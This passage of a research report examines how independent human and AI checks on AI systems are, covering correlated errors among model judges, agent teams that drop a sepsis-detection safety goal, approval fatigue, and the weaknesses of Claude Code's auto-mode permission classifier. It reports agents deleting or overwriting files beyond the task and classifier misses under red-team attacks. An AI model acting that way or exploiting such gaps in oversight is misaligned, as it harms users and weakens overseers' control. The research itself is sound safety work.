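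Shared mistakes also distort the grades when one model marks another's answers. A model that relies on its own knowledge to mark will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and reject a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

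### Why accuracy mattered more than model family

Taking the checker from a different model family, meaning a different line of models, usually from another developer, may do little to reduce the errors that both models share. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. The main comparison used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

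The joint-failure rate is the product of the two error rates plus a part that depends on correlation. Gorbett and colleagues calculated each part separately for the three families with more than one model. With the first type of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation part from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, but the product rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%.

Greater accuracy reduces both the product of the two models' error rates and the amount by which their shared errors exceed that product. Using probes instead of written answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The errors were no less correlated than before, and nearly all of the improvement came from the product of the error rates, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%.

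The importance of correlation also depends on how rare errors are. The next table applies the formula to two equally accurate models.

| Share of cases in which both are wrong | Each wrong in 20% of cases | Each wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation of 0.36 | 9.8% | 0.37% |
| Correlation lowered to 0.26 | 8.2% | 0.27% |
| Correlation still 0.36, error rates halved | 4.2% | 0.18% |
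| Independent errors | 4.0% | 0.01% |

The models in the experiment were close to the case in the first column, where halving the error rates reduces joint failures almost as much as full independence would. If errors are rare, halving the error rates still helps more than a modest cut in correlation, but full independence would reduce joint failures by a factor of about 37. Fail-safes usually guard against rare failures, so they would benefit most from a fully independent check, but switching to a different model family falls far short of full independence.

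Model family is also a poor predictor of how often a particular pair will fail on the same cases. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so anyone choosing a checker has to test the pair on cases like those it will face.

Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some of them without that knowledge. One can ask each model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if two models do this, they share an error. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

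### Nine judges with about two votes

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that such a panel is worth:

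effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth no more than 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine AI models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Agreement was also a weak sign of correctness. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Panels of people were worth roughly twice as many independent votes as panels of models, though that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

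Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people also differed on many of the questions. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes.

A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judge configurations that were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But in Kohli's panel, the three most closely correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Kohli's best judge did as well as the panel or better, but identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers.

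### Agents that leave the problem to each other

AI checkers can also fail without a shared blind spot. One possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else, as Sagan feared guards would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency among AI agents by giving the same task either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

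In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made these goals incompatible, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. Treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test, and nobody else, would already have cost $1,445 per patient.

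The teams tended to give up safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. The gap did not grow with capability in a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

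Each coder was responsible for one part of the sepsis program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where the same differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model identified these behaviours from the agents' transcripts. It had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its findings.

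Reviewing each other's work did not reliably help the teams, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since they did not test more often.

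A single agent running on the same model did much better, so the model could detect the danger and the teams failed for some other reason. Using different models for the coders might make them less likely to miss the same problems, but it would not by itself make anyone responsible for the finished program. The study tested only Anthropic's models, so it can't show whether mixed teams would behave differently.

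### Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes a way to measure whether a checker is independent of a particular machine. An organisation plants errors that the machine did not make, and counts how many the checker misses. It then counts how many of the machine's own errors the checker misses, and divides the second rate by the first:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the machine's own errors / miss rate on planted errors

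A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A higher ratio means the checker is especially likely to miss this machine's errors, and a lower ratio means it is especially good at finding them.

Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 pieces of code, 100 of which have a security flaw, and a second model reviews them. The reviewer also receives 100 planted flaws.

| Type of flaw | Planted flaws missed | Author's own flaws missed | Ratio |
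|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1 |
| Wrong access rules | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 6 |
| All flaws | 10 of 100 (10%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 3.5 |

If the two models failed independently, the reviewer would miss about 10 of the author's flaws. In this example it misses 35, or 3.5 times as many. This overall ratio combines memory errors, where the reviewer fails independently of the author, with access rules, where it is very unreliable, so Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of flaw. He would repeat the measurement whenever either model changes. The same method could test a classifier that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action.

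The miss rate matters as well as the ratio. A reviewer that misses 90% of the planted flaws and 90% of the author's own has a good ratio of 1 but is almost useless. The planted flaws also have to be about as hard to find as the author's. If they are easier, the ratio will be too high even for a reviewer that shares no blind spots with the author.

### Tests, analysers and proofs

Ghanem argues that conventional software tools are usually a more independent check on an AI model than a second AI model is. Two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public code, including its mistakes. A static analyser, which searches code for known types of fault, follows fixed rules. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it crash. A formal proof shows that a program satisfies a precise specification, and a proof checker can verify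 each step of the proof, regardless of who or what wrote it.

The main weakness of these tools is that they miss some types of fault. An analyser finds only the types that its developers had in mind, and a fuzzer may miss a program that leaks data without crashing. In the invented example, such tools might find most of the memory errors, for which the reviewing model was already an independent check, but few of the wrong access rules, for which it was not. Ordinary tests are independent only if they don't come from the model that wrote the program. If that model writes both, the program may pass because the tests contain the same misunderstanding.

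None of these tools can show whether the specification is right. Researchers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, but the proof depends on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware, and it can't show that the specification covers everything users need. In the sepsis task, a proof could have shown that no program would meet both goals on those patients, but it couldn't have shown whether to spend more money or miss more cases.

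### What Ghanem leaves to people

Ghanem thinks machines cannot take over three functions. The first is deciding what a system is for. He thinks the people responsible for the system are entitled to make that choice, though he does not claim they choose well. The second is accountability, since current law holds a person or an organisation responsible for an AI system's risks. He concedes that a country could change that law.

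None of this requires a person to approve every action. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws without human help. Ghanem would let machines act alone where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and where an independent check exists. An AI system could run a fuzzer in an isolated environment without supervision. It could also block suspicious network traffic at once, if the block expires automatically and stays within limits a person has set. For code that controls logins, he wants a person to review each change before seeing the model's reasons for it.

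He proposes these rules but reports no experiment of his own to support them. He does describe how researchers could use his ratio to test his claim that reviewers lose their independence if they read the model's verdict first.

The third function is the power to stop the whole system. An attacker who corrupts training data shared by several models may weaken both the model that writes the code and the models that check it. The stop mechanism therefore has to work without relying on any of those models. A simple automatic device could do this, but someone would still have to set its limits and be responsible for them.

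## People and classifiers that approve the actions of AI agents

Coding agents, such as those that attempted Knight and Leveson's missile task, work by running commands on a computer. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The user types a request, such as fixing a bug. The AI model replies with an action, such as reading a file or running a command. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result. The model then chooses its next action, and this cycle may repeat hundreds of times in one session. The agent usually has the same access to the computer as its user, so it can delete anything the user can.

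Most harnesses can stop before a risky action and ask the user. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command. According to Anthropic, the user can approve it, approve it and stop further questions about similar commands, or refuse. Nothing runs until the user answers, so waiting only delays the work. This makes waiting a safe state for a coding agent, which it was not for a Patriot battery facing a real missile.

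Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, the agents overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and the rest leaked secrets such as passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved permanent loss. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which "~" stands for.

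Weak review by the user contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. People seldom write a public report when a prompt works, so these figures show ways that approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. This suggests that people read plans but approve commands without reading them, although most commands are harmless and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions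 start in a mode that skips the prompts.

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The published figures imply this breakdown:

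| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too, so a second check by these testers would have added very little protection.

Anthropic makes the product it was testing, and it published the results when it announced that the classifier would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm them. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rates for this comparison, and a check that blocked everything would have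 scored 100%. Accounting for these problems could narrow the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but it probably would not reverse it for commands this obviously dangerous.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with classifier approval. But users chose the approval mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

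Interviews and surveys suggest that people often approve agents' actions out of habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reviewing prompts because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. People who use automatic approval can still pay attention, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

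### When asking more often lets more danger through

If reviewers tire, a system that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run without review, and a simulated person reviews the rest. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action:

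r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward. Over all 125 actions in the test set, this reviewer's reliability averages about 48%.

Lowering the threshold for review means fewer dangerous actions skip it, but each extra question tires the reviewer, so the best threshold is somewhere between reviewing every action and reviewing none.

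| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan stresses that this is a modelling result, not a study of people. The reviewer's decline is an assumption in the formula, and the rest follows from it. The test set is small and deliberately difficult, and one person labelled it. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately when they judged the same actions, so which actions count as dangerous is partly a matter of opinion.

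Anthropic's experiment gives evidence of the decline, but its testers started at about 17%, not 100%. A reviewer that unreliable would add little at any threshold. Asking people for approval less often would help only if they then read the remaining prompts properly.

### A classifier that sees the actions but not the reasoning

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier decides on most of the actions that the user would otherwise be asked to approve. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

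Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second Claude model judges an agent's riskier actions before they run. Some routine steps, such as reading a file, need no approval. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions.

Hiding the agent's text from the classifier prevents the agent from talking it into a bad decision with a persuasive justification. It also protects against deference, much like hiding the first radiologist's verdict from the second. Hiding the results of the agent's actions keeps out hostile instructions in web pages or files that the agent has read. When Anthropic included both the text and the results, the classifier did worse on test cases in which an agent had gone too far. When it was given only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed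 the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Without the agent's reasoning, however, the classifier can't check where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague. Even with the reasoning hidden, the classifier may also miss the same problems as the agent, because both are Claude models and models from one company tend to make similar mistakes.

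The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, like a reactor that shuts down only when two channels both signal danger. In tests published in March 2026, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it raised misses from 6.6% to 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

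With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says this figure does not apply to ordinary use, since the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

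A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. It therefore asks the user few questions, mostly when something is already going wrong.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves. The finding that testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands does not contradict this advice, because those testers were answering a stream of routine prompts. The experiment did not measure how well an engineer does when stopping to examine one change to a production system.

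### What the request leaves unsaid

The classifier did far worse on deliberately ambiguous tasks than on Anthropic's own cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the task were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond those limits. Among the actions it judged, the classifier missed 70% of those that went beyond the limits and blocked 32% of those that were permitted. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the kind of task and do not think the two results contradict each other.

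A follow-up on the same tasks shows why the miss rate was so high. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but does not say whose. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the checker approves when the agent proposes deleting another person's. When Yang and colleagues added the missing restriction to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

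| | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A checker could only have guessed at such a rule, so stronger models unsurprisingly did not reliably do better. One stronger model cut Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the same model raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

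Hiding the results of earlier actions from a checker can also make it miss more. When several models took the same test, stating the limits reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and showing the results as well reduced them to 2%. Without stated limits, showing the results did not help overall. A checker has to know both what the user allows and what the action would affect.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs, none of them proposed a forbidden action. But Yang and colleagues had copied the limits from the answer key, and real users would have to think of the right ones themselves. The study did not test incomplete or mistaken limits, or include attackers who adapt to the checker.

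### Showing people what an action would do

The user often knows of a restriction that their request left out, which gives them some evidence the classifier lacks. But this knowledge is of little use if the approval prompt does not show what the action would affect.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. For example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

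| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and after statistical adjustment the organised one led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Organising the evidence may help, but the study was too small to establish that. People were faster with the organised version than with the log.

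These are the best results for human approval among the studies in this section, but they probably overstate how well approval would work in practice. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious, and each made only 12 decisions. In ordinary work, dangerous requests are rare and prompts are frequent. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, about twice as long as with the short description. Under that pressure, people might stop reading the better evidence too.

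Hossain and colleagues also used the same record of events to block actions automatically. In tests with two small AI models under attack, blocking reduced the number of runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The blocking relied on complete and trustworthy records, which real systems may not provide.

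### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to avoid tiring people is to let them decide once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride and answering email. Seven actions went beyond the task, for instance reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

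The first group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model allows or asks | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
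| Approval rate when asked about such actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

People who set their own rules blocked less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action, by 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group. Yet they felt as much in control as participants in the other groups.

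The trial doesn't show why this group approved more of the requests it saw. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The four categories were also very broad, so a firm "never" could have blocked useful actions. But that doesn't explain why only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private data, since every request to read it in the simulation was unwanted.

The second group's result also weakens the case for systems that send difficult cases to a person. The model referred all seven unwanted actions to the user, but users approved 46% of them. However, they were supervising a fictional day, with none of their own money or messages at stake. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others, but the result was similar among the people assigned at random at the start.

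### The case for designing around the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers have left nearly all the work of oversight to users without giving them the means to do it. Users have to get a job done with the agent while supervising it, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. People who leave the work to a machine also lose the skill they need to judge it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

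Approvals also create a longer-term risk, because developers may use them to train or evaluate later versions of an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals rewards the agent for writing confident summaries. The next version could then be harder to oversee, even if nobody intended that.

The proposed remedy is to take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Developers could ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, or could group related actions so that users review a complete piece of work. Employers could require breaks, have staff do some tasks without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers still notice them. Most developers who use coding agents today both approve the agent's actions and benefit from finishing quickly, so employers could also assign the approval to someone else.

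Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine only returns results, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation and may trust a wrong one.
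- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has shown this, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now.

The diagnosis has good support, including Anthropic's data on prompts, but the remedies have less. Mitchell and colleagues drew them from earlier research on automation and did not test them together on people who supervise agents. The experiments on automation bias found that making people think first helps only in some settings. Several proposals also take time, so they suit a few important decisions better than hundreds of small ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results.

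Having users review an agent's work in batches looks the most promising, since they reject 39% of plans. But a plan can't show everything the agent will do, so users would also need to review the finished changes before they take effect.

### Prohibitions, sandboxes and undo

A fixed prohibition is the simplest safeguard that does not need anyone to judge each action. In Claude Code, a user or an employer can write a rule that forbids a tool or a command. The harness enforces the rule regardless of the model's output, whereas an instruction in the request only influences that output. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, these prohibitions apply even in the mode that skips all permission checks. Unlike most of the rules in Yan's trial, they also settle the decision in advance.

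Rules that prohibit commands usually match their text, so a differently written command with the same effect can get past them. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. Zhong and colleagues traced 52 of their 290 reports to filters that checked the text of a command rather than its effect. Auto mode also has broader prohibitions on certain kinds of action, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, but it relies on the classifier to recognise such actions.

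A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, no matter how the command is written. Like the conflict monitor at a junction, it works without interpreting the task. But a sandbox that is too strict blocks legitimate work, such as running tests. Some harnesses then offer to repeat the command outside the sandbox, and users who often see this offer may turn the protection off, as F-16 pilots might have done with a system that kept interrupting them. If the sandbox is too loose, the agent can still damage every file inside it.

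The third approach is to make actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what it changed and undo it. They tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects that damaged files. In eight, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agents mistook the damage for part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and the user had to answer fewer questions.

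| | How it prevents harm | When it needs the user's attention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The user refuses a bad action | Before each risky action | People stop reading, or can't see the effect |
| Fixed prohibition | The harness refuses it | When someone writes the rule | Covers only what the rule describes |
| Sandbox | The action can't reach anything outside | During setup, and when it blocks useful work | Does not protect what is inside |
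| Reversible changes | The user or agent undoes the damage | Once, at the end | Some actions can't be undone |

Overwriting and deletion made up 83% of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, and in principle an undo function could have reversed them. Undo can't make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS also prompts the user before the agent reads a sensitive file. Undo also doesn't cover what happens on other computers. People may also come to approve changes out of habit at the final review, but reviewing changes once per task requires far less reading than approving every command.

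A user could therefore prohibit the agent from touching passwords, confine it to one project and let it edit freely there, with every change reversible. That leaves a much shorter list of actions that are sometimes necessary but hard to undo, such as sending a message, making a payment or changing a system that customers are using. It makes most sense to interrupt a person for these actions, with the evidence on the screen and enough time to read it.

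## Laws that require a human check

Several laws now require a person to check an automated system's decisions. A legislature can make an employer appoint and train that person and install a stop button, but it cannot ensure that the person makes different mistakes from the machine. At most, it can make independence more likely, for example by regulating what the person sees, in what order, and how much time they have to decide.

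### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. An official introduction, the European Commission's *AI Act*, lists credit scoring, exam marking, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. The makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

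- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The law requires all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate". Of the four questions to ask of any check, it deals best with the one about reaching a safe state.

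| Question | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the overseer have separate evidence? | Enough understanding to monitor the system and detect anomalies | Whether the overseer sees anything the system did not |
| Does the overseer judge independently? | Awareness of automation bias | Whether the overseer sees the machine's answer first |
| Can the overseer reach a safe state in time? | A way to stop the system safely | How much time the overseer must have |
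| Does anyone test the overseer? | The ability to monitor and interpret the system | How many errors an overseer may miss |

Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The students in Skitka's study knew that their automated aid made mistakes but still followed most of its wrong instructions. A stronger rule could require overseers to record their own view before seeing the machine's, although the evidence for such designs is mixed.

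A company's compliance is also hard to establish. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works by pressing it, but would need an experiment with people to find out whether a tired employee would press it at the right moment. The problem extends beyond Europe, since Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements.

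### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This check resembles the double reading of mammograms, except that the two people are confirming an answer the machine has already given. Both may defer to it, and in Skitka's simulated cockpit, adding a second person with the same aid made no significant difference. Both may also repeat the software's mistakes, since it is likely to confuse people who look alike, and human checkers will find the same faces hard to tell apart.

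Suppose each checker accepts 30% of the false matches. If their errors were independent, both would accept 9%. With an error correlation of 0.5, both would accept 19.5%, according to the joint-failure formula. The second checker would then catch only about a third of the false matches that the first accepted. An agency could try to lower the correlation by showing each checker several similar faces without revealing which one the software had chosen.

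EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second check takes staff and time, which a busy border post may not have. But in these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment that followed a Commission proposal of November 2025, postponed them:

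- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and biometric identification.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The reasons given in the amendment are delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

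A company that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years.

The amendment also weakened a related duty to train staff. The Act originally required companies to ensure that people working with AI understood it well enough. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Training alone did little to reduce automation bias in the experiments, so the change may do little direct harm. But employers now have less reason to find out whether their overseers understand the system.

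### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), instead gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the EU's highest court first interpreted Article 22 in a case about credit scores.

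SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

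In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the judges rejected that argument in three steps:

1. "Decision" is a broad term in the GDPR and can include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which nobody disputed.
3. The score affected the woman significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

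The score was itself an automated decision because the bank relied heavily on it. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's action had counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

Under this reasoning, the test is how far the score determines the result, even if a bank employee reads the file and signs the refusal. In effect, the court treated consistent deference to the score as a reason to regard the machine as the decision-maker.

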